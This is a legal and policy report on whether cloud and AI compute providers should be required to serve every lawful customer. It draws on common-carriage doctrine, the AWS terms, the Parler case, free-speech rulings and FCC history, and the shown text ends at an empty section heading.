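# Should cloud providers have to serve every lawful customer? Common carriage, public utility duties and essential facilities applied to AI compute

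## What cloud providers sell and when they may refuse a customer

Cloud providers are companies that rent out processing power, storage and networking in data centres. The processing power, called cloud compute, includes the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. Three American providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, receive about three fifths of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. Like most private firms, they may generally turn customers away.

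Whether cloud providers should stay free to refuse customers is disputed. Some legal scholars and policy groups want them to carry duties like those of railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers, which must serve any eligible customer who accepts the published terms. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, a winter 2026 article in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that computing has become an essential, standardised service, generated at a distant plant and delivered over a network, and that high entry costs and economies of scale leave the market to a few large suppliers. Some AI governance researchers want providers to stay free to refuse, and some of them want the law to require refusal in certain cases. Their reason is that a developer without its own data centres has to rent the computing power for a large AI model, so a provider can stop a dangerous project by closing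 the developer's account.

### From bare machines to finished software

The usual formal definition of cloud computing is on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of computing resources. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), adopts this definition. Customers can increase or decrease their use of the pool with little help from the provider's staff.

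Providers sell from this pool at several levels. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents basic resources such as servers, storage and network connections, and runs its own software on them. Under platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also manages the environment in which the software runs, and the customer brings only its application. Under software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished application, such as online email for a monthly fee, without dealing with servers. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a blueprint for US legislation, notes that the practical line between IaaS and PaaS has long been blurry and that market analysts often combine the two. A statute that covered only "infrastructure" could therefore lead to disputes over which products it covered.

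Access to AI models does not fit this scheme neatly. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs its model on computers that it owns or rents, and other firms send it requests and pay for what they use. Market analysts count at least part of this business as a platform service, so a developer can be both a cloud customer and a cloud provider. Anthropic, for instance, has named Amazon's cloud business as its primary training partner and sells access to its own models to thousands of firms.

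The effect of a refusal depends on who refuses whom. If a model developer turns away a software company, that company can try another developer, or rent machines and run a model itself. But if an infrastructure provider cuts off a model developer, everyone who builds on the developer's models may lose service too, including customers who did nothing to provoke it.

### Posted prices and private contracts

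A customer can rent the same kind of chip in two ways. The first is on demand, at a list price. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, publishes its standard terms as the *AWS Customer Agreement* (AWS 2026). The contract takes effect when the customer clicks to accept it. An account requires a valid email address and form of payment. The customer pays the posted charges, normally each month, and may leave at any time. Amazon may raise the charges on 30 days' notice.

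Training a large model takes thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most widely used AI chips) that work in parallel and exchange data continuously at very high speed, as Jackson and Hogg explain. A developer therefore needs a connected cluster, not separate machines rented from the public price list. Buyers on this scale negotiate their own contracts. Oracle has signed a deal worth 300 billion US dollars to supply OpenAI with computing power. The chip designer Nvidia has agreed to buy, through 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave, which rents out only AI compute, fails to sell.

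Many arrangements fall between the click-to-accept account and the cluster contract. Ramzanali describes private "committed spend" discounts, which reward a customer for promising to spend a certain sum, and "cloud credits", which also lower what a particular customer pays. The posted price is often only a starting point. These differences matter because one of the main legal tests for common carriage is whether a business holds itself out as serving the public indiscriminately. The click-to-accept account looks much more like such an offer than the cluster contract does.

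### The default freedom, and five kinds of refusal

In the United States, as in most market economies, a private company may choose its customers and need not give a good reason. Four bodies of law limit that choice. Under contract law, a provider that has begun service may stop only on grounds the contract allows. Anti-discrimination law forbids refusals made for certain reasons. US federal law, for example, bars refusing to contract because of a person's race. A dominant firm's refusal can violate competition law, but only in limited circumstances. Sanctions law, by contrast, forbids providers to serve listed persons or countries.

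Within those limits, the word "refusal" covers five different acts. A law that forbids one of them may leave the others open.

A provider can reject an applicant, who has no contract yet and so can rely only on the general law. The provider may know very little about the person using an on-demand account, so some proposals would add a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which would require providers to verify and record who their customers are.

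A provider can suspend a customer, which stops the service but leaves the contract in place. AWS may do so immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the use poses a security risk to its services or to any third party, could expose someone to liability, or could be fraudulent. It may also suspend a customer for breach of contract, unpaid bills or insolvency. AWS can suspend all or part of the service, and it can suspend a single end user of the customer. The contract also requires a customer that learns of a violation by one of its own users to suspend that user at once.

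Amazon's standard terms let AWS terminate a customer's agreement "for any reason" on at least 30 days' notice. AWS may also terminate immediately for some serious breaches, or to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". Under the same contract, Amazon may disclose a customer's data to a government only if the law or a binding order requires it, but a request is enough for Amazon to end the service. As far as the contract is concerned, officials could therefore have an account closed without going to court.

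The harm from a termination depends partly on how long the customer has to move. A customer that AWS drops on ordinary notice has 30 days after the end date to retrieve its data, if it has paid its bills. The contract does not guarantee this period to a customer whose account Amazon closes for cause or at a government's request. Ramzanali points out that large datasets take a long time to move and that providers charge fees for taking data out. The customer also can't expect much compensation for a wrongful cut-off, because the agreement excludes claims for lost profits and unavailability, and caps most other liability at what the customer paid for the affected services over the previous 12 months.

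Forbidding a use is narrower than any of these, because the customer keeps its account but may not do certain things with it. The AWS *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) prohibits illegal or fraudulent activity, violations of the rights of others, the encouragement of violence or other serious harm, child sexual exploitation, attacks on computer systems, and spam. Amazon may investigate a suspected violation and remove or disable access to the offending content or resource. The *Google Cloud Acceptable Use Policy* (Google, 2025) also forbids illegal activity and the promotion of violence that can cause death or serious harm.

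Amazon's general list of forbidden uses doesn't mention training AI models or the dangerous capabilities a model might have, although separate terms apply to particular services. A safety refusal is a provider's denial, suspension or termination of service because it judges the customer's use dangerous. If the project breaks no law and attacks no one's computers, the list may give Amazon little basis for such a refusal. Amazon could still suspend the account if it reasonably found a security risk to third parties, or terminate it with 30 days' notice. It would then be relying on its broad discretion rather than a specific rule, and a duty to serve would remove that discretion unless it came with a safety exception.

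Finally, a provider can keep a customer but offer it worse terms or a later place in the queue. This is hard to detect when prices are private, and the customer has no written refusal to show a court. It matters a lot now because AI chips are scarce. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on an October 2026 earnings call that the company installs an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for AI work, about every 14 seconds, and that customers use up new capacity almost as fast as it arrives. Google's chief executive also said the company was working to bring more capacity online. A start-up that receives its cluster a year after a competitor may be no better off than one that was refused. But some customers must wait during a shortage whatever the law requires, so a duty to serve would need a rule about who goes first.

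### How concentrated the market is

The most widely cited market shares come from Synergy Research Group, which tracks spending on cloud infrastructure. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon had 26% of the world market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. The market totaled $168 billion that quarter. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, and SpaceX, which has taken over the AI company xAI, had 3%. Anthropic and CoreWeave had 2% each.

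Much of the policy debate, including a winter 2026 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, still uses older market shares of 29%, 20% and 13% for the three leading cloud providers. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives those figures for the third quarter of 2025, along with a combined share of 63%, up from 61% two years earlier. By the third quarter of 2026, the combined share was back to 61%. Google had gained three points and Amazon had lost three, while newer firms took business from established ones.

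The three largest cloud providers hold 61% of the world market, which makes it concentrated, though not extraordinarily so. In other American industries, Ramzanali finds that the top three firms hold 35% of commercial banking, 63% of the passenger airline market and 68% of fixed broadband. Those figures are national while the cloud figure is worldwide, and he notes that cloud concentration is higher in many other countries than it is worldwide.

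These shares are at best a rough guide to AI compute. They cover IaaS, PaaS and hosted private cloud together, and TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) cites Synergy's estimate that AI-specific services make up only about a third of that total. The shares therefore understate the size of AI specialists. CoreWeave sells only AI compute, so its 2% of the whole market would be roughly 6% of the AI portion. Anthropic's 2% overstates the capacity it adds to the market. That share comes from platform services, and Anthropic rents capacity from Amazon, so it does not represent a separate stock of machines that a rejected customer could use instead.

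Clusters that companies build for their own use are not part of the cloud market. Google, for example, trains and runs its Gemini models in its own data centres, which involves no rental. Jackson and Hogg distinguish such private clusters from government-funded facilities and from "public" clouds, which are public only in the sense that anyone can in principle buy from them. The boundary can shift because the owner of a private cluster may decide to rent it out. For computing in general, TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that 36% of all workloads ran in the cloud in 2025 and the same share ran on companies' own premises.

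Quarterly revenue is also a poor measure of how much capacity providers have already promised. Oracle's 4% is roughly $27 billion a year, and its contract with OpenAI alone is worth about eleven times that. A newcomer who wants a large cluster competes for the capacity that such contracts leave.

### Four legal ideas that could limit refusal

Lawyers who want to restrict a provider's freedom to refuse customers draw on four ideas. A common carrier offers carriage to the public and must serve all who ask, without unjust discrimination. A public utility supplies a necessary service, and a regulator sets or supervises its prices, quality and duty to serve. In competition law, an essential facility is an input that a dominant firm holds and that rivals need but cannot practicably duplicate. A neutrality rule forbids a provider from treating customers in similar situations differently in access,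 price or quality.

Usage of the term "neutrality" varies. The article in Issues in Science and Technology describes neutrality rules as generally combining equal treatment with an obligation to serve all customers on reasonable terms. Separating the two is clearer, because a provider could accept every applicant and still give its own subsidiary priority, or treat all its customers alike and accept very few of them.

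| Idea | Whom it binds | Whom it protects | What triggers the duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common carrier | A business that offers carriage to the public at large | Anyone who asks for carriage and accepts the terms | Holding out to the public, or a statute that classifies the business as a carrier | Courts, and a regulator where a statute provides for one |
| Public utility | A supplier of a necessary service, often with an assigned territory | Eligible customers in the area served | A statute, licence or franchise | A regulatory commission, subject to review by the courts |
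| Essential facility | A dominant firm that controls the input | Rivals that need the input in order to compete | Denial of an input that rivals cannot practicably duplicate, without adequate justification | Competition authorities and courts, usually after the refusal |
| Neutrality rule | The providers that the rule names | Similarly situated customers, especially those that compete with the provider's own products | Different treatment in access, price or quality | The regulator or court that the rule designates |

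## Common carriage: serving everyone who asks on equal terms

The common carrier's duty to serve everyone who asks began in medieval England, where it applied to occupations known as "public callings". The first reported case, in 1348, involved a ferryman, and by the seventeenth century the duty extended to innkeepers, farriers and carriers of goods. The Ohio Court of Appeals outlined this history in a June 2026 ruling, quoted at length in *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors.

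Courts originally used common carriage to hold carriers to a stricter standard of care. Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, in *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Malcolm Wilkey (1976) explains that a carrier who sought the public's business was liable for the goods almost as an insurer would be, because shippers had no control over them in transit. Regulation of prices and service came in the late nineteenth century, with the railways.

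The railways gave large shippers secret discounts. Standard Oil got rebates of up to 50% while farmers and small businesses paid full price, according to Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025), in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 made railways publish their rates and forbade rebates and secret departures from those rates. In *Cellco Partnership v. Federal Communications Commission*, another opinion from the Washington appeals court, Judge David Tatel (2012) describes how Congress extended the duty to telecommunications. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 brought telephone and telegraph companies under the railway statute. The Communications Act of 1934 then moved them to a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and largely copied the railway statute's wording.

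Section 201 of the Communications Act of 1934 requires a carrier to provide communication service "upon reasonable request" and to charge "just and reasonable" rates. Section 202 forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in charges or services. These duties depend on each other. If a carrier had to serve everyone but could charge what it liked, it could turn away an unwelcome customer by quoting an absurd price.

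### What makes a business a carrier

The 1934 Act does little to identify carriers because it defines a common carrier as "any person engaged as a common carrier for hire", which Tatel calls "unsatisfyingly circular". Lawyers have developed four accounts of what makes a business a common carrier, and the case for including cloud providers differs under each.

One justification for common carrier duties is monopoly. O'Riordan explains in *An Examination of the Application of Common Carrier Regulation to Entities Providing New Telecommunications Services* that economies of scale prevented the competition that would have kept early communications rates low and stopped discrimination between customers, so the government regulated these services instead. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market but compete with one another, so this rationale supports a duty to serve only where a customer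 can find no other supplier, as might happen with a very large cluster. Much existing law also does not fit the rationale. Wilkey notes that courts have upheld close regulation of carriers that had nothing like a monopoly, including the fairly competitive industries that Congress regulated in the Motor Carrier Act of 1935.

Public importance is a broader ground. In Munn v. Illinois (1876), the US Supreme Court upheld a state law that capped prices at Chicago's grain warehouses, reasoning that property becomes "clothed with a public interest" when its use affects the whole community. Cloud computing would easily qualify. Ramzanali points out that cloud outages have grounded flights and halted government services. Food and housing would also qualify, yet grocers are not generally considered common carriers. The Ohio court read Munn more narrowly, as explaining why a legislature may regulate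 an important business. On that reading, a judge cannot declare a business a common carrier just because it is important if no statute does so.

Some lawyers think a company owes this duty in return for a public grant, such as the power to take land for a railway line or a licence to use radio spectrum. Tatel reasoned somewhat like this in Cellco, saying that Verizon was free not to sell mobile internet service, but had to accept the form of service the regulator prescribed if it wanted a licence. Cloud providers need no such licence to rent out processors. Many American states give data centres tax exemptions and could ask for open access in return, but providers would then be taking on a new duty.

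The remaining account, known as "holding out," is that a business becomes a common carrier by offering its service to the public indiscriminately. Wilkey's court chose this account because it gives a workable way to tell common carriers from private ones. The distinction depends on how a carrier treats the people who ask for service, regardless of how many customers it has.

### The two NARUC tests

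The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), which represents state regulators, brought two cases against the FCC that the federal appeals court in Washington decided five weeks apart in 1976. Lawyers call the cases NARUC I and NARUC II. Judge Wilkey wrote both opinions, and each contains its own two-part test, although people often speak of "the NARUC test".

NARUC I concerned businesses that planned to sell radio dispatch services to customers such as taxi fleets. The FCC wanted to keep these businesses free of carrier regulation. Wilkey asked first whether there would be "any legal compulsion thus to serve indifferently" and, if not, whether the nature of the business gave reasons "to expect an indifferent holding out to the eligible user public". No rule required the dispatch firms to accept any particular customer. They would probably sign long contracts with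 a stable group of clients and have good reason to choose new ones individually, since each client's methods and busy hours had to fit with those of the others on the system. The court therefore agreed that the firms were not common carriers, but left the question open in case they later behaved like carriers.

NARUC II was about two-way, non-video communications over channels that cable television companies had to lease out. In that case, *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Com'rs v. F. C. C*, Wilkey (1976) set two requirements for a communications common carrier, both of which must be met. It must undertake to carry for all people indifferently, and its customers must "transmit intelligence of their own design and choosing". He found that the leased channels met both. He also held that a company can be a common carrier for some of its activities and a private business for others, so a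 cloud provider could be a common carrier for only some of its services.

Under NARUC I, a carrier can serve a specialised clientele, so a cloud provider could qualify even though few people need a rack of AI chips. A carrier can also refuse business of a type it does not normally accept, and it can turn customers away when it has no capacity left, so the chip shortage would not by itself end a provider's carrier status. A provider would lose that status if its practice were to make "individualized decisions, in particular cases, whether and on what terms to deal". The test also depends on what a business does, so a firm that serves everyone is a carrier even if no law requires it to serve everyone.

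### How bargaining takes a service out of carriage

Cellco shows how much room for bargaining is enough to keep a duty to deal from being common carriage. In 2011 the FCC ordered mobile data providers to let other networks' customers use their networks while travelling, an arrangement called roaming. The 1934 Act bars the FCC from treating mobile internet providers as common carriers. Verizon sued, arguing that a duty to deal with every other network amounted to common carriage.

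Tatel compared the order with rules for cable television that the Supreme Court had struck down in 1979. Those rules made cable companies open channels on a first-come, nondiscriminatory basis, forbade them to influence what people broadcast, and limited what they could charge. The roaming order demanded much less. A network had to offer terms unless roaming was technically infeasible, but the terms only had to be "commercially reasonable", and the network could tailor them to the other side's circumstances. The FCC would judge reasonableness on sixteen listed factors plus a catch-all. Because the order left so much room for individual bargaining, the court held that it did not impose common carriage on its face. It warned that the result might change if the FCC applied "commercially reasonable" as if it meant "just and reasonable".

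The ruling has limits as a precedent. Tatel described a grey area between clear common carriage and clear private carriage, where he deferred to the FCC's classification. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference to agencies in 2024, so a court today would have to classify such a rule for itself. Tatel also noted that the same appeals court had earlier let Verizon negotiate individual deals while it remained a common carrier. Individual bargaining is therefore good evidence that a business is a private carrier, but a firm that the law already classes as a common carrier doesn't stop being one by bargaining.

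Cellco suggests a milder alternative to common carriage for cloud compute. A statute could require the large providers to make every eligible AI developer a commercially reasonable offer. This would stop providers from refusing to negotiate at all, but they could still charge a start-up more than a favoured partner or place it further back in the queue.

### A virtual machine, a training cluster and a model interface

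The cloud product most like common carriage is the on-demand virtual machine, a share of a physical server that software presents to the customer as a separate computer. Amazon rents these at posted prices through click-to-accept accounts, which is very close to holding itself out to serve the public. Some customers get private discounts and credits, which weakens the comparison, but a customer can still rent at the list price without negotiating.

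A common carrier must carry something as well as hold itself out to the public. The test in Ohio's common law is whether the provider transports people or property from place to place, and the Ohio court described the core case as a carrier that takes someone's property and delivers it unaltered. A virtual machine mostly processes data, and the output may look nothing like the input. The argument for calling this carriage is that the customer chooses both the data and the software that changes them, so the provider adds nothing of its own. Cloud storage fits better because the customer gets back the same files it put in, though the service is closer to warehousing than to transport. A court applying the common law would probably hesitate to call either service carriage. Telecommunications law offers little help either, because the FCC decided decades ago to keep data processing separate from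 regulated telecommunications (Werbach 2011, *The Network Utility*).

A negotiated training cluster fails the common-carrier test much earlier. Like the dispatch firms in NARUC I, the provider signs long contracts with a few large clients, has to fit their demands together on shared equipment, and decides case by case whom to supply and at what price. No existing law requires it to do otherwise. So the common-law duty does not cover the product that developers of the largest models most need.

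Developers often sell access to their AI models through a model interface with posted prices and standard sign-up terms, so they may well hold themselves out to the public. But the customer writes only the query, and the model generates the reply. The Ohio court drew this distinction for Google Search. It was willing to assume, for the sake of argument, that Google had a duty to transmit a user's query fairly, but it found that Google composes the reply itself, whereas traditional carriers "do not create the cargo they transport". A model's reply is newly composed text, so the court's objection applies to it at least as strongly.

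Nie and colleagues treat the whole cloud as one service and argue that, unlike search or social media, it isn't personalised and "can, or should" be uniform. Uniform service is already largely possible for virtual machines, which providers meter by the hour. For clusters, the claim is really about what should happen, because uniform service would mean changing how the industry sells them.

### Escaping the duty through the small print

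Under the holding-out test, a business is a common carrier if it chooses to serve everyone, so a firm might avoid the duty to serve by reserving the right to refuse customers. Amazon's standard terms already allow it to end an agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. Critics call the test circular because the duty applies only to firms that have not said they might refuse.

Judges in two federal appeals courts disagreed in 2022 about whether social media platforms are common carriers, in cases about state laws that restricted how the platforms remove posts and users. The Eleventh Circuit, which includes Florida, reasoned that they were not, partly because users had to accept their terms and community standards before joining. In the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, Judge Andrew Oldham answered that every carrier has terms and that the test is whether it offers the same terms to everyone.

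Oldham is closer to NARUC I on this point. Wilkey wrote in that case that carrier status depends on what a business actually does, not on what anyone calls it. He was rejecting the FCC's claim that it could confer or withhold the status as it pleased, and it would be odd to let a company choose its own status when the court denied that choice to the regulator. A provider that almost never uses its right of refusal, or uses it only under general rules, still has a practice of serving everyone. Identity checks would not change this if every applicant had to pass the same ones.

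A firm can still avoid common carrier duties by changing how it sells. If Amazon interviewed each applicant and set each price individually, its virtual machines would no longer meet the test, but it would lose much of the business it wins by letting new customers start work within minutes. Providers of training clusters would lose no business this way, because they already negotiate every deal.

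A legislature can close this loophole by imposing the duty to serve on anyone who rents out more than a certain amount of computing power. The law would then supply the legal compulsion described in NARUC I, and the provider's usual practices would no longer matter. But the law's supporters could not justify it by saying that providers had volunteered to serve everyone. They would need to show that the market is too concentrated, or that access to compute is too important to leave to private choice.

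### Amazon and Parler

The best-known refusal by a cloud provider came in January 2021, when AWS cut off Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington described the events in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc* (2021). Parler had used AWS since 2018, claimed 15 million accounts, and preferred to remove as little content as possible. AWS said it had repeatedly reported violent posts to Parler in the preceding weeks and received no adequate response. On 6 January, supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. Twitter and Facebook banned Trump on 8 January, and Parler's installations rose 355%. Parler later acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence".

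AWS wrote to Parler on 9 January that it would stop hosting the service because Parler had no effective process for complying with the terms of service and posed "a very real risk to public safety". Parler went offline the following night. This was a safety refusal in the sense used here, though the danger came from what people posted rather than from anything the computers did.

Parler sued AWS on 11 January and sought an order restoring its service while the case went on. It claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter to restrain trade, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. It also claimed that AWS had broken their contract by not giving Parler 30 days to fix the problem, and had interfered with Parler's business relationships. Parler did not claim that AWS was a common carrier, and it did not invoke the First Amendment, which in any case restrains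 only the government.

Judge Barbara Rothstein denied the order on 21 January. She found no evidence that AWS and Twitter had acted together. Parler complained that AWS had not suspended Twitter over similar posts, but AWS did not yet host Twitter's main feed and so could not have suspended it. The contract claim failed because, although one clause gave either side 30 days to cure a breach, the next allowed AWS to terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and any breach gave it that right. Parler did not deny that some posts broke the rules. The interference claim depended on the other two, so it failed as well.

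Rothstein accepted that Parler's losses might be irreparable, since the company said it faced extinction, but noted its admission that money could compensate for much of the harm. She also rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content so soon after the riot. Her ruling concerned only the temporary order and did not dismiss the underlying claims. *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that, on the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones web presence through a Russian-owned service.

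A carriage duty would have changed the legal argument, but it might not have changed the outcome. AWS enforced a policy against content that was "defamatory, obscene, abusive, invasive of privacy, or otherwise objectionable". A carrier could hardly refuse lawful traffic because it found the content objectionable. Much violent and abusive talk is lawful in the United States, where the government can punish incitement only if it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. AWS would have had to rely on a published rule against content that promotes violence and show that the rule was reasonable.

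AWS would also have had to show that it enforced the rule evenly. Parler's comparison with Twitter failed because AWS did not host Twitter's feed, but under a rule like section 202, Parler could have asked how AWS treated the other sites it hosted that carried users' posts. If AWS had given those sites weeks to clear a backlog, giving Parler one day's notice would have looked discriminatory. Rothstein would also have weighed the public interest against a legislature's decision that such customers should have service. Even so, AWS might have won, since Parler admitted the backlog and had no working system to deal with it.

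Equal treatment would have done less to help Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Nie and colleagues cite it as another service harmed by cloud companies' discretion, because Google and Amazon stopped it from using "domain fronting", a technique that disguises where internet traffic is going. Signal had relied on this to reach users in Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. A provider that bans a technique for all its customers doesn't discriminate against any of them, so Signal would have had to argue that the ban itself was unreasonable.

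### The free-speech objection

American law generally protects private parties from having to publish speech they reject, and companies have used that protection to fight carriage duties. Justice Clarence Thomas addressed this conflict in April 2021 in Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute, a dispute over whether Donald Trump could block critics from his Twitter account. The Supreme Court found the case moot, but Thomas wrote a separate opinion, which no other justice joined and which binds no court. He saw a fair argument that some digital platforms resemble common carriers closely enough for a legislature to limit their right to exclude people.

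Texas passed a law of this kind later that year, barring the largest social media platforms from removing users' posts because of the viewpoint expressed. The Fifth Circuit upheld it in NetChoice v. Paxton (2022), the case in which Oldham discussed terms of service. He wrote that removing posts is censorship, not protected speech, and that common carrier doctrine also supported the law. The Eleventh Circuit had just blocked most of a similar law in Florida.

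In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court set both rulings aside because neither court had considered the full range of services the laws might cover. Justice Elena Kagan nonetheless wrote for the majority that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts into a feed, and that the Fifth Circuit was wrong to think otherwise. She also suggested that transmitting direct messages may involve less editorial choice than curating a feed. The majority did not decide whether any platform is a common carrier.

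Ohio then tested the doctrine without a statute behind it, suing in June 2021 for a declaration that Google Search was a common carrier. The state alleged that Google favoured its own products in the results. A judge refused to dismiss the claim, as the Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022) announced. Jones Day (2025), the law firm that represented Google, won dismissal of a separate claim that Google was a public utility. In August 2025 the trial judge, James Schuck, ruled for Google on the remaining claim. MLex's *Google not a common carrier, Ohio state court judge rules* (2025) reported his reasoning that a common carrier does not select what it carries, while Google selects at every stage what users will see.

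The appeals court agreed in June 2026, in a ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy. It held that Google does not transport other people's property unaltered and does not offer its results indifferently. Users pay nothing to search, so there was no rate for a court to review, and any order would have had to dictate the content and ranking of the results. Calling Google a carrier would therefore trigger First Amendment scrutiny rather than avoid it. The judges also suggested that federal law might override such a duty, and they left any wider regulation to the legislature. Goldman (2026), in *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)*, scornfully dismisses the whole campaign as a fad for restricting the editorial decisions of internet publishers.

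Most of these reasons apply only weakly to a company that rents out processors. AWS does not rank its customers' websites or arrange them into a feed. Visitors to a website usually don't know who hosts it and have no reason to think its contents express the host's opinion. Cloud customers also pay metered prices, which a regulator could review as it reviews electricity or telephone rates. But the Ohio court's reluctance to extend an old doctrine to a new business without a statute still applies. The court noted that the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit had doubted whether even Gmail, which looks more like a carrier than search does, could be a common carrier.

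Amazon's decision to drop Parler was motivated by a judgement about speech, but the Supreme Court has not treated every choice about whom to host as expression. In Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), it held that the government could require law schools to admit military recruiters on equal terms, because the schools were not speaking when they hosted recruiters and remained free to criticise them. Amazon would be in a similar position if it had to host a site it disliked. When AWS defended the Parler suspension, Rothstein credited an interest in preventing violence, not an interest in conveying Amazon's own message.

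The speech claim is even weaker for a training cluster, which has no audience while it runs, but much stronger for a model interface. Developers train their models to answer in a certain way and to decline some requests, and a duty to answer every lawful request would override those choices. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

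If renting processors is not speech, a provider that refused to host a training run because it thought the resulting model would be dangerous could not rely on the First Amendment to defeat a duty to serve. It would need a safety exception in the statute that created the duty.

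## How telecommunications law kept computing outside common carriage

It is doubtful whether renting out processors counts as carriage at common law, and US telecommunications law more clearly excludes it. Since 1971 the FCC has distinguished moving data, which a common carrier must do for everyone on equal terms, from processing it, which a company may do for whomever it likes. Congress wrote a version of that distinction into statute in 1996. The Sixth Circuit's January 2025 ruling on how to draw the distinction, *In re MCP No. 185* (also called *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*), leaves agencies little room to change it.

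### The computer utility

In the mid-1960s a typical IBM mainframe rented for about $30,000 a month, so only large organisations had one. Time-sharing let outsiders use these machines through terminals connected by telephone line. The computer switched between users so quickly that each seemed to have it to themselves. In his 2011 article *The Network Utility*, Wharton legal studies professor Kevin Werbach recounts how engineers came to expect a "computer utility" alongside the electricity and telephone companies. Douglas Parkhill's 1966 book described such a utility as a public system that would sell processing to many scattered users at once and expand as demand grew, much like today's cloud.

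Economics seemed to favour the computer utility. Grosch's law, a rule of thumb that engineers then accepted, held that a computer's performance rises with the square of its cost. A machine that cost twice as much would do four times the work, at half the cost per calculation. If that held at every size, the owner of the biggest computer would always undersell its rivals, and the market would tend towards a monopoly like AT&T's in telephones. Regulators had to take the prospect seriously. The time-sharing business was worth about $70 million in 1968, and analysts expected it to pass $1 billion by 1973. But the computer utility faded after the recession of 1970–71 hit that business, and engineers later rejected Grosch's law.

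### Computer I: open lines, unregulated computers

The FCC's interest in computing began partly with a refusal to serve. Bunker Ramo, an early computer services firm, supplied stockbrokers with share prices through terminals in their offices. In 1964 it developed a version that also let brokers place trades and send one another messages. AT&T and Western Union refused to provide the lines, arguing that passing messages between brokers was carriage, on which carriers had a protected monopoly. Bunker Ramo replied that such messages made up only about 2% of the communications traffic. Western Union then launched an almost identical service of its own. Bunker Ramo complained to the FCC, but settled with AT&T and withdrew the product before the FCC could rule.

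In 1966 the FCC opened an inquiry, now known as Computer I, into whether companies that sold remote computing should be common carriers and how to stop existing carriers from denying them the communications lines they needed.

In its tentative decision of 1970, the FCC called data processing "essentially competitive" and saw no need to regulate it. It cited estimates of more than 800 service bureaus, more than 5,000 companies selling spare computer time and over 1,000 banks offering processing to their customers. Entering the market took little capital. The FCC kept this position in its final decision in 1971, though it had said it would look again if the industry's structure changed significantly or abuses emerged.

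The companies that owned the lines faced stricter rules. They remained common carriers and could sell data processing only through a separate company that dealt with its parent at arm's length. AT&T could not sell it at all, because it had agreed in a 1956 antitrust settlement to stick to regulated communications. A federal appeals court struck down some of the detailed restrictions in 1973 but upheld the basic scheme.

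Werbach gives another reason for leaving computing unregulated. The FCC generally believed it had no power over the terms on which one carrier leased lines to another. Computing firms classified as carriers would therefore have lost the FCC's protection when they asked AT&T for a connection.

Lawyers still differ over what Computer I did to centralised computing. In CircleID's *Battling Over Clouds*, law professor Susan Crawford relays Steve Bickerstaff's 1999 argument that the decision left nobody able to run a computer utility, because AT&T was barred from the business and anyone else would have depended on AT&T's goodwill for transmission. Werbach credits the same decision with clearing the way for the personal computer and the internet. These accounts are compatible, since small distributed computers may have prospered partly because large central ones never got going. They also mean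 the FCC never had to find out whether a successful computer utility would need regulating.

### Computer II: basic and enhanced services

The Computer I test sorted services by the kind of processing they involved, and the FCC judged mixed services one at a time. This became unworkable as the telephone network came to run on computers, so the FCC replaced the test. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the replacement in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982). It explained that the FCC had given up looking for an "enduring line of demarcation" between communications and data processing.

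Computer II, decided in 1980, separated "basic" from "enhanced" services. A basic service transmits information such as voice, data or video, and carriers had to provide it to all customers at published rates and on equal terms. An enhanced service is anything offered over the network that goes beyond basic transmission. Letting a subscriber interact with stored information is enough to qualify, even if the service doesn't change the customer's information. Enhanced services fell outside Title II, the part of the Communications Act that contains the common carrier duties.

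Adding processing to a basic transmission service did not free the transmission from carrier regulation. In the mid-1990s, the FCC ruled that AT&T's frame relay service, which carries data between a business's sites, involved both a basic transmission service and an enhanced service that contained it. In a 1992 order, the FCC recalled that it had classed even protocol processing, such as converting data between the formats of different networks, as enhanced. It also recalled that under Computer II, AT&T and the regional Bell telephone companies could generally sell enhanced services only through separate subsidiaries.

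This arrangement benefited companies that offered enhanced services. They could demand lines on the same terms as anyone else and were still free to choose their own customers. In the late 1980s the FCC also kept them exempt from the access charges for interstate use of local telephone networks.

### Broadband moves between the categories

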